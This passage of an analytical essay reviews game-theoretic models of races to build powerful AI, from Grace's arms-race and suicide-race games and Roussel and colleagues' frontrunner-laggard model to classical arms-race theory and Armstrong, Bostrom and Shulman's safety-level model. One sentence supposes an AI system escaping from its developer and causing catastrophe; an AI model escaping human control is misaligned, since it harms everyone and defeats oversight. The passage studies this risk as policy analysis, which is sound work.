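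Against a rival that accelerates, a country always does better to accelerate too, even if c is enormous, because it will suffer c either way. Abraham and colleagues observe that in all their games a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. This depends on the assumption that a = 0, meaning that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the risk.

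If a second accelerating country adds a further loss of ac, accelerating is the best reply to acceleration only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > ac. With the invented numbers, a loss of 3 and risks that add up fully, a country would gain 2 and lose 3 by accelerating, so it would keep to the baseline whatever its rival did. The report's appendix describes a game in which mutual caution is the only equilibrium, but it requires the cautious country to be more likely to finish first. Added risk produces the same result without that odd assumption.

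Several other models share the fixed cost. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it does not affect the decision about when to deploy. In the forum post, only the winner's system can cause doom, so racing is the best reply to a racer at any probability of doom below 100 percent. Its author adds in the comments that mutual restraint can become the only equilibrium if the loser's system is dangerous too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later Rand paper (Root, 2026), lets the risks accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh, in whose model firms can change speed at any moment, also find that racing is an equilibrium at low and intermediate risk but not at high risk.

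### From an arms race to a suicide race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares three games. In the arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In the "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anybody builds, and builders lose another 1. The third game combines them, with a 50 percent chance of doom if anyone builds. If the players survive, a lone builder takes the other's 10.

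| | Neither builds | Build alone | Stay out alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Mixed game | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the rival does. The mixed game is a Stag Hunt, so building is the best reply to a rival who builds, but refraining is the best reply to one who refrains. In the suicide race, building is never better, even if the rival builds.

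Grace chose a 50 percent probability of doom for illustration, but her payoffs also determine the probabilities at which the game changes. If p is the probability of doom, the payoff from building alone is 9 − 20p, which is positive when p is below 45 percent. Against a builder, the payoff is −1 − 10p from building and −10 from staying out, so building is better when p is below 90 percent. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma below 45 percent, a Stag Hunt between 45 and 90 percent, and a game in which nobody should build above 90 percent.

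Grace says that her parameters are made up and that extinction is not 10 times as bad as the research costs of powerful AI. The lower limit depends heavily on that figure. If doom were rated 100 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the Stag Hunt would begin at about 8 percent, so players would be much less willing to start a race. The upper limit would stay at 90 percent, so they would be no less willing to join one. This is because a second builder doesn't make doom more likely, so the severity of doom doesn't affect the choice of a player whose rival is already building.

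Racing and staying out may not be the only replies. Grace also offers a spreadsheet model in which each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and part of its safety work benefits the other. In one case where intuition seems to favor racing, an unaligned system has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent spends everything on speed. If the player concentrates on safety, its own chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero. The model still favors safety, because half of the player's safety work reaches the opponent, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the opponent using that work, since the player would otherwise lose most of its reason to do it.

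Grace returned to the subject a little over three years later. People had told her that the AI companies were obviously racing, and that the companies themselves said they were. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagines cities that hurry to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry is real, but it is not evidence that a city gains by having the biggest horse.

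### Two countries that are not equal

The games so far have two identical players, but real rivals rarely start out equal. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause.

Their model has these parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, from 0 for equal states upward.
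- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is relative to a safe win and can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome of the race less predictable.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which leaves a 15 percent risk.

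If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). With σ = 0.1 this factor is about 4.5, so if the two states are otherwise equal, the racer wins 82 percent of the time. Both states lose C if the catastrophe happens, and its probability depends only on who wins.

The model has four regimes. The limits in the table come from setting W = 1 and σ = 0.1 in the formulas in the paper's appendix.

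| Regime | Equilibrium | Equal states | Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Subversion has no counterpart in the symmetric games. The frontrunner pauses because it has a good chance of winning without taking risks. The laggard would probably lose if it also paused, so it gambles when C is moderate. If the lead is the same but C is above 3.6, the laggard no longer thinks the gamble is worthwhile.

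Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. But a state that pauses in their model is still competing, because it can win. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. If one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the pausing state wins 18 percent of the time, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 percent. Safe Harmony therefore depends on the chance that the pausing state wins. Suppose a pausing state had no chance of winning, and equal states still valued a mutual pause halfway between winning and losing. Racing while the other state pauses would then be the better choice up to C = 2.3 instead of 1.6. Racing would be the best reply to a racer at any C, and Safe Harmony would disappear.

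The 15 percent is the paper's estimate from surveys of AI researchers, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often around 5 percent. With a 5 percent risk, equal states would enter the Trust regime at C = 2.9 instead of 1.6 but reach Safe Harmony at 5.2 instead of 8.9. The limits move in opposite directions because risk and speed go together in this model, so a safer racer also gets less of a head start. The parameter σ has a similarly large effect. A higher σ makes racing less decisive, and doubling it to 0.2 lowers the Safe Harmony limit for equal states from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins.

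In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applied the model to Amodei's essay of September 2026. Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China through export controls on chips. Sinha described this as Subversion, with the leader pausing and the laggard expected to race. He is right that in the model the laggard stops when it fears the catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips doesn't make it stop. But a wider gap also makes the laggard's racing less dangerous. With a lead of 0.2, a laggard that races against a pausing frontrunner wins 38 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7 percent. With a lead of 0.5, it wins 3 percent of the time and the risk is 0.4 percent.

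Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe uncontrolled AI would do great harm, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. This evidence may show that officials' estimates of C are rising, but none of it measures how many times worse a government thinks the catastrophe would be than losing the race. That number matters because, in the model, a government that puts C at 1 makes the opposite choice from one that puts it at 10.

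## What do the classical models of arms races say?

In most of the games so far, an actor has a fixed opinion of what its rival will do. Older models of arms races show how such opinions can reinforce each other until states race even though they would rather not. In these models, however, a state usually fears what its rival might do to it, so only part of their reasoning applies to a shared catastrophe.

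### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting, described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the amounts of arms that two states hold, then

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms grow, or shrink if it is negative. The reaction terms, ky and lx, make a state arm faster the more arms its rival has. The fatigue terms, αx and βy, slow a state's arming as the burden of its own arms grows. The grievance terms, g and h, represent hostility that doesn't depend on the rival's arms, and a negative value means goodwill.

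The first state's arms stop changing when x = (k/α)y + g/α. One more unit of arms on the other side therefore eventually adds k/α units to the first state's level, and the second state responds to those with (k/α)(l/β) units of its own. If this product is below 1, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race settles down. The condition for stability is therefore

αβ > kl,

which means that the product of the fatigue coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients.

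Suppose both grievances are 10 and the two states always have equal arms. In the stable race below, each reaction coefficient is 1 and each fatigue coefficient is 2. In the runaway race, each reaction coefficient is 2 and each fatigue coefficient is 1.

| Each state's arms | Speed of growth, stable race | Speed of growth, runaway race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
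| 20 | −10 | 30 |

The stable race ends with 10 units on each side. The states would have stopped at 5 if neither had reacted to the other, so mutual fear has doubled their arms. The runaway race gets faster the longer it lasts, but one state could stop this by reacting less. If one reaction coefficient fell from 2 to 0.4, the product of the two reaction coefficients would be 0.8, below the fatigue product of 1. The race would then settle, though only at 150 units for one state and 70 for the other.

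Goodwill matters most in a race that could run away. If both grievances are −10 instead of 10, representing goodwill, each state's arms in the runaway race grow at a rate of x − 10, where x is the amount each state has. Two states that start with 8 units each will disarm completely, while two that start with 12 each will arm without limit.

The equations include only one loss, the burden of the arms. They leave out war and accidents and don't model states' choices, so they can't show whether a state would gain by holding back.

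### The security dilemma

Richardson's reaction terms need an explanation, especially when neither state wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz supplied one in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But the navy Britain needed to protect its shipping was large enough to raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade.

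Jervis starts from the Stag Hunt, in which every state's first choice is for all to disarm and its last choice is to be the only one disarmed. States that doubt each other may still not disarm, though they would all prefer it. Even a state that trusts its rival today can't be sure who will govern that rival in ten years.

Jervis found a real example of such a ranking in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that it left out the case in which neither side built, which biased the analysis. An argument for racing has the same gap if it covers only what happens when the rival races.

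For Jervis, the strongest force behind the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it were disarmed and its rival were not. A hunter who will starve without food today may go after the rabbit even if he trusts the others. A state that can survive being cheated, however, can wait to see what its rival does. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could tolerate some Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

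The severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to defend one's own, and on whether states can distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis combines these two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states may still be able to feel safe together |
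| Offensive and defensive weapons look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and an aggressor's weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

The balance between offense and defense also affects whether a race escalates without limit. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's new weapons with 50 cents of defense, an increase of $100 leads to responses of $50, $25 and so on, until the race fades. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50, the responses are $150, then $225, and they keep growing. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before the First World War well, because governments then believed that the offense had the advantage and raised their military budgets sharply when their rivals did.

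Europe's leaders were wrong about their own weapons, because trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood this, but they behaved as if they lived in something close to the doubly dangerous one. The dilemma can therefore come from a mistaken belief about weapons as well as from the weapons themselves.

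Jervis uses nuclear missiles to show how a different weapon could end the need to react. Missiles on land can destroy other missiles on land, so each side's new missiles threaten the other's ability to retaliate. Missiles on submarines are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines. If both sides relied on submarine missiles, each could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Jervis concedes that a government may respond anyway, out of fear that others will see a smaller arsenal as a sign of weakness.

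Jervis admits that navies and tactical air forces are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. He also warns against seeing the security dilemma everywhere, since British leaders who did so treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited and they could reassure him.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The security dilemma explains why states fear each other, but rational players of a Stag Hunt could still choose the outcome they both like best. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether fear alone could stop them from choosing it. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

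In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a book chapter first published as a Rand paper in 1958, Schelling (1980) gives each player a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both do. A player that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and the victim gets −0.5. Each player also has a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through madness or an accident.

If the rival has a 20 percent probability of attacking, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 for holding back and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for attacking, so holding back is better. If the probability is 60 percent, holding back gives 0.1 and attacking gives 0.2. The two choices are equally good at 50 percent.

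The players' fears jump at a threshold instead of building up gradually. If both probabilities are below 50 percent, both players can see that neither has a reason to attack, so the only danger is the one they started with. If either probability is above 50 percent, one player will attack in self-defense, the other foresees this, and war is certain.

In Schelling's model, a gradual build-up occurs because each side has an imperfect warning system. The system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and instructions that make one error rarer make the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence that one has started. It is then more likely to launch its own bombers by mistake, and its rival, seeing this, has reason to accept weaker evidence too.

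Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a point for every point the other's rises. An initial increase of 1 point on one side then grows to about 1.33 points, and the other side's chance rises by about 0.67. If each side responded by a full point or more, the increases would have no such limit. As in Richardson's model, stability requires the product of the two responses to be below 1. Unlike Richardson's states, which react automatically, Schelling's governments choose their best reply.

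Both sides would be safer if they made their systems less sensitive together, but neither wants to do so alone. Schelling suggests that a rich country might pay to improve its rival's warning system, since this would make both countries safer. A government could also weaken its own ability to attack by surprise.

This model resembles a shared catastrophe more closely than the other classical models do, because the harm can begin with an accident. But the accident is an attack by one player on its rival, and a player who expects to be attacked can avoid the worst result by striking first.

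### How a small doubt can undo restraint

In Schelling's simple game, everyone knows everyone's payoffs, so a small risk stays small. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) instead assume that each government's cost of arming, c, is known only to that government. The cost can include political and moral objections as well as money. If neither side arms, both get 0. A government that arms gets −c, plus a small gain μ if its rival doesn't arm. A government that doesn't arm loses d if its rival does, and d is larger than any possible c.

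A government with c below μ will arm whatever its rival does. Every other government has Stag Hunt preferences. If a government thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it will arm too when

c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

In an example with invented numbers, d = 10, μ = 0.4, and the rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. There is a 5 percent chance that a government's cost is below 0.4, in which case it will arm whatever its rival does. With p at 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.88, so any government with a cost below 0.88 will also arm, which is 11 percent of possible governments. Setting p to 11 percent raises the share to 18 percent, and repeating the calculation raises it to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 percent. Both governments are then certain to arm, although there is a 95 percent chance that any given government would have been happy to disarm if its rival did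 too.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that restraint unravels completely, however small μ is, if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost, where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. This condition ensures that there are always enough governments just above the current threshold for the unraveling to continue. If all the uncommitted governments in the example had costs above 1, the process would have stopped at 0.88 and restraint would have been possible. Restraint could also have survived if one side's true cost had been public, because the unraveling requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost.

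Talk can help prevent an arms race even if nobody enforces promises. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still follow if governments keen to arm admitted it and the others promised peace. But talk helps in another equilibrium they find, where the most aggressive and the most peaceful governments both say "Dove" and those in between say "Hawk".

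If both governments say "Hawk", neither arms. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both arm. If both say "Dove", a peaceful government holds back and an aggressive one arms. Governments between these two types say "Hawk" because it tells them exactly what their rival will do, and they value knowing this more than the others do. By identifying themselves, they also make trust possible for the rest. The governments that say "Dove" are then split by a gap in costs between the peaceful and the aggressive, and fear can't spread across it.

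With the invented numbers, solving their equations gives these results:

| | No talk | Talk, 5% committed to arming | Talk, 0.1% committed to arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 0% | 44% | 86% |
| One arms alone | 0% | 24% | 10% |
| Both arm | 100% | 32% | 4% |

Talking brings a risk that one side will arm alone, because a peaceful government can't tell an aggressive government's "Dove" message from a sincere one. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed an agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, with no intention of keeping to it. The table doesn't show that there is always another equilibrium in which nobody believes any message, or that talk is useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where every government would arm anyway.

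### What the superpowers wanted, and what they thought the other wanted

Whether talk could have helped during the Cold War depends on what each superpower actually wanted. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) tried to measure this by comparing survey data from the United States Senate with data from people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, and by reviewing the two governments' public declarations. He questioned the usual view that the nuclear arms race was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

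He proposed a "Perceptual Dilemma" instead. Each side most wants both to reduce their arms, but believes the other most wants to be the only one armed. Each has the preferences of a player in a Stag Hunt but thinks its rival has those of a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each therefore expects the other to arm whatever happens, and arms in response.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, concludes that both superpowers' preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that the Perceptual Dilemma became the better model only in the later years.

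This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The stand-ins could report only what they thought Soviet leaders wanted, and politicians have good reasons to describe themselves as peaceful, whether in a survey or in a speech. Jervis cites evidence that beliefs about the rival changed among American military officers. In a survey from the 1970s, 36 percent of them considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

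He also shows why a false belief about a rival can be hard to correct. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that the NATO treaty gave no cause for fear to any nation that wasn't planning aggression. Anyone who believes this will take Soviet objections to the treaty as proof that the Soviet Union is planning aggression, even if its government is simply afraid.

### When the danger isn't the rival's hostility

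A state in Jervis's dilemma fears conquest, and one in Schelling's game fears a surprise attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the loss d comes from facing a better-armed rival. All three losses depend on what the rival does, or could do, to the state, but a shared catastrophe needs no hostile act. An AI system could escape from a well-meaning developer, and it would do the same damage as if an enemy had built it.

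Trust in the rival's intentions is therefore less reassuring. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other built more weapons, because they trusted each other and had a common enemy. Neither would have had the same reason to welcome a dangerous experiment by its ally.

Arms also protect a state in these models. A government that arms in Baliga and Sjöström's model never suffers the loss d, and a player who strikes first in Schelling's game can't be attacked by surprise. But joining a race in which a catastrophe would fall on everyone doesn't protect an actor from a rival's accident, unless finishing first would stop the rival's project.

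Restraint can still break down, but for a different reason. If the rival races, some of the damage would happen anyway, so joining looks better. With Conitzer's payoffs, an actor's own project adds damage r if the rival abstains and ar if it races, where a is the added-risk share. If the rival races with probability p, the expected damage from joining is p(1 − a)r lower than if the rival were certain to abstain. So (1 − a)r plays roughly the same role as d in the arms race, measuring how much the rival's racing strengthens the case for joining.

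If the risks add up fully, the term (1 − a)r is zero, and doubts about the rival can't make joining more attractive. For two independent projects with a 10 percent risk each, the term is a tenth of r. If the risks have a common cause, the term equals r, and a few committed racers could set off the same kind of chain as in the 5 percent example. The fear of losing to the winner adds to this effect whatever a is. A race to superintelligence probably involves that fear too, and to that extent the classical models apply directly.

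The committed racers may also differ from those in an arms race. A government that arms against a peaceful rival gains at the rival's expense, but an actor that races alone when a catastrophe would fall on everyone endangers itself too, so it will race only if it values the prize at more than r. It may want the prize very badly, or it may think the danger is small. An actor that thinks the danger is small could be sincere about its peaceful intentions and still race, so a rival that wanted to stop it would have to convince it that the danger is greater.

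## How much safety do racers give up?

In the classical models, governments choose whether to arm and whether to attack. A developer that has joined a technology race also chooses how much of its time to spend on safety.

The best-known model of this choice is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

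A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The catastrophe is shared because every team gets 0, but it need not destroy everything. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the payoffs would also fit an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology.

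### Two teams, one of them ahead

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If both were completely safe, A would win, and the payoffs would be 1 for A and 0.5 for B. But A's score would be −0.1, and B could beat it by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7, which would raise B's payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.7.

A can prevent this by giving up some safety itself. If A's safety level is s, B has to go just below s − 0.3 to overtake it, because A is 0.3 ahead in capability. B gets about s − 0.3 by overtaking and 0.5s by letting A win, so it has no reason to overtake if

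0.5s ≥ s − 0.3, which means s ≤ 0.6.

A therefore chooses 0.6, the highest safety level at which B will let it win, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. B stays close behind with a safety level of 0.3, which gives it the same score, so A can't relax. (The model gives the win to the more capable team.)

For a lead of Δ, enmity e and safety level s, the condition is (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ. The winner's safety level is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

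The payoffs are now 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so both teams are worse off than if they had been completely safe. But only B would have a reason to break an agreement on complete safety, since A would win under it anyway.

The winner's safety level falls to 0.2 if A's lead is only 0.1. If the teams are equally capable, it falls to zero and a disaster is certain. Neither team can prevent this alone, because a team that took more care would lose to one that took none. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the smallest difference in score decides the race.

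### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. If μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. They compare three cases. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own. They may know only their own, or they may know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

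| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

More enmity makes the race riskier because a team that is behind loses more by letting the leader win. The leader then has to give up more safety to stay ahead. Bova and colleagues show that sharing the prize would reduce enmity in this sense.

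With more teams, the two strongest are usually closer in capability. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, which for μ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. More teams also raise the risk when nobody knows any capabilities, but for a different reason. A team's own carelessness can only cause a disaster if that team wins, and one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so cutting corners adds less to the risk of disaster than it would for one of two.

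However, when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams lowers the risk. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

The most surprising result is how information affects safety. When teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, they can't react to being weak or to having a rival close behind, so they all choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. Strong teams use part of their advantage to be safer, but this brings the scores closer together and makes it easier to overtake another team by cutting corners.

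If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. These happen more often than races in which every team is weak, because two strong teams can also be close, so public information is the riskiest case in the table. But the order can change when μ and enmity are low. With μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own.

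Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. This was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, when AI companies publish test results for each new model.

### If a team could leave

The teams in this model can't stay out of the race. If B in the example could withdraw for good, and A could see this, A would have no rival and could be completely safe. B would then get 0.5, compared with 0.3 if it stayed in. In general, the weaker team never loses by leaving if A responds with complete safety, because B gets 1 − e by leaving and (1 − e)s by racing.

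In a close race, even the stronger team might want to leave. If A's lead were 0.1, racing would give A 0.2 and B 0.1, but either would get 0.5 by leaving and letting the other build the system safely. The team that stayed would get 1, so each would prefer the other to leave, much as in a game of Chicken.

But a withdrawal helps only if it is visible and hard to reverse. If A didn't notice that B had left, it would keep its safety level at 0.6, and B would get 0.3, the same as if it had stayed. If A did notice and became completely safe, B could return with a safety level just below 0.7 and win.

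The model also has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds the system, so it can't show whether the teams would prefer that. It leaves out disasters caused by the losing teams' systems. These omissions matter when using the model to argue about whether to race at all. The model shows how dangerous a race can become once everyone has joined, but a team's low safety level in the model isn't evidence that the team was right to join.

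### When luck partly decides the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but let luck affect who wins. Two states compete for a military technology, and a disaster would harm all states equally. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m = 1, 65 percent if m = 6, and more than 99 percent if m = 50. The earlier model is the limit in which m is infinite.

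This removes the certain disaster between equal teams. Suppose two equally capable states know that they are equal and have the same safety level, s. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth es to it, so it gains mes/4 for each unit of safety it gives up. The cost is 1/2 per unit, because the lower safety matters only if it wins. The gain equals the cost when

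s = 2/(me).

With an enmity of 0.9, the two states are completely safe if m is below about 2.2. Their safety level is 0.74 at m = 3, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.19 at m = 12. States in a very uncertain race give up little safety because doing so would hardly improve their chances of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of increasing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their fission results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible. Secrecy and spending rose sharply, and the work later went ahead despite fears that a test could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had entered the war by then, which could explain the hurry just as well.

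Luck also changes how information affects risk. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only if m is above 6. As luck matters more, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small lead no longer guarantees victory, while states that know only their own capability respond more slowly. A state that knows nobody's capability, including its own, never makes the race riskier than one that knows its own.

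The warning about openness in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore doesn't apply to every race. With these values, the risk is about 49.5 percent under both kinds of information, even at the infinite limit, so the states would make almost no difference to it by keeping their capabilities secret.

The missile race of the 1950s shows that a state can act on a false belief that it is behind. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' interpretation, Soviet leaders had exaggerated their strength to discourage the United States, but the exaggeration had the opposite effect because they didn't prove their claims. The example shows how quickly a state built weapons,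 but it doesn't measure how much safety the state gave up.

The paper also considers races in which the loser's work can contribute to a disaster. Overall safety is then a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. If both have equal weight, half the effect of each state's care comes when its rival wins. Each state values that outcome less, so it takes less care. With two states that don't know their capabilities, μ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no luck, the risk of disaster rises from 50 percent to 75 percent.

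This doesn't contradict the result from Conitzer's game, where the risk added by a second racer made an actor less willing to race, because the two results concern different choices. Conitzer's players decide whether to run a dangerous process at all, while these states are already running one and choosing how careful to be. Because overall safety here is an average, a second state doesn't add danger merely by taking part, and the risk rises only because both states become less careful.

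### Waiting to learn

A state in these models chooses its safety level once, but a real developer could also wait until it understood the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait. Each state's knowledge has three levels and may rise by one level in each period. At the third level, the state can use the technology without danger. Before that, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version if it has reached the second level, or wait. The weaker version is safer but less likely to win. Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if its rival wins.

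In one example, the leader is at the second level and the laggard at the first. Enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of reaching the next level. If a state's most powerful version has a 16 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk of disaster is about 17 percent.

If the most powerful version has a 22 percent chance of disaster, the states can do much better, because there is an equilibrium in which both wait. The race ends safely if the leader reaches the third level first. If the laggard catches up before that, both deploy the weaker version, which has a 5 percent chance of disaster. The overall risk is about 4 percent. Waiting is in the leader's own interest, since its expected payoff is about −0.10 if it waits and −0.22 if it deploys its most powerful version at once.

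Reducing the most powerful version's risk from 22 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk from about 4 to about 17 percent, because the states would stop waiting. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They consider only the safest equilibrium, so the overall risk at 22 percent could be higher if each state expected the other to rush. Beyond a certain point, making the version even safer does reduce the overall risk.

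*Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs on laggards from the earlier model, in which a closer race is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. In its model, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so catching up makes the race more dangerous. A laggard that is hostile and fairly capable uses the technology even while behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Whether helping a laggard makes everyone safer therefore depends on how much it minds losing and how far behind it is.

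In this model, deploying first can also protect a state from its rival, because winning ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster. A state might therefore deploy a technology it considers dangerous in order to stop a more reckless rival.

In the model, a state that waits keeps learning and can still win. The model also assumes that enough learning removes the danger completely. States therefore need to wait only for a limited time, which is easier than giving up the technology for good.

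### Races in which players copy success

The evolutionary model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) assumes that developers are more likely to copy a strategy if it earns more, not that they calculate a best reply. Each developer either always follows safety precautions or never does. Unsafe developers advance s times as fast as safe ones (s is a relative speed here), but they may lose all their gains in a disaster.

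When the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way, two safe developers each expect half the prize in a given time. Two unsafe developers, who work s times as fast but face a probability p of disaster, each expect (1 − p)s times as much. Everyone is therefore better off with safety if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe development spreads through a well-mixed population unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, unsafe development spreads when p is between 33 and 78 percent, even though everyone would be better off with safety.

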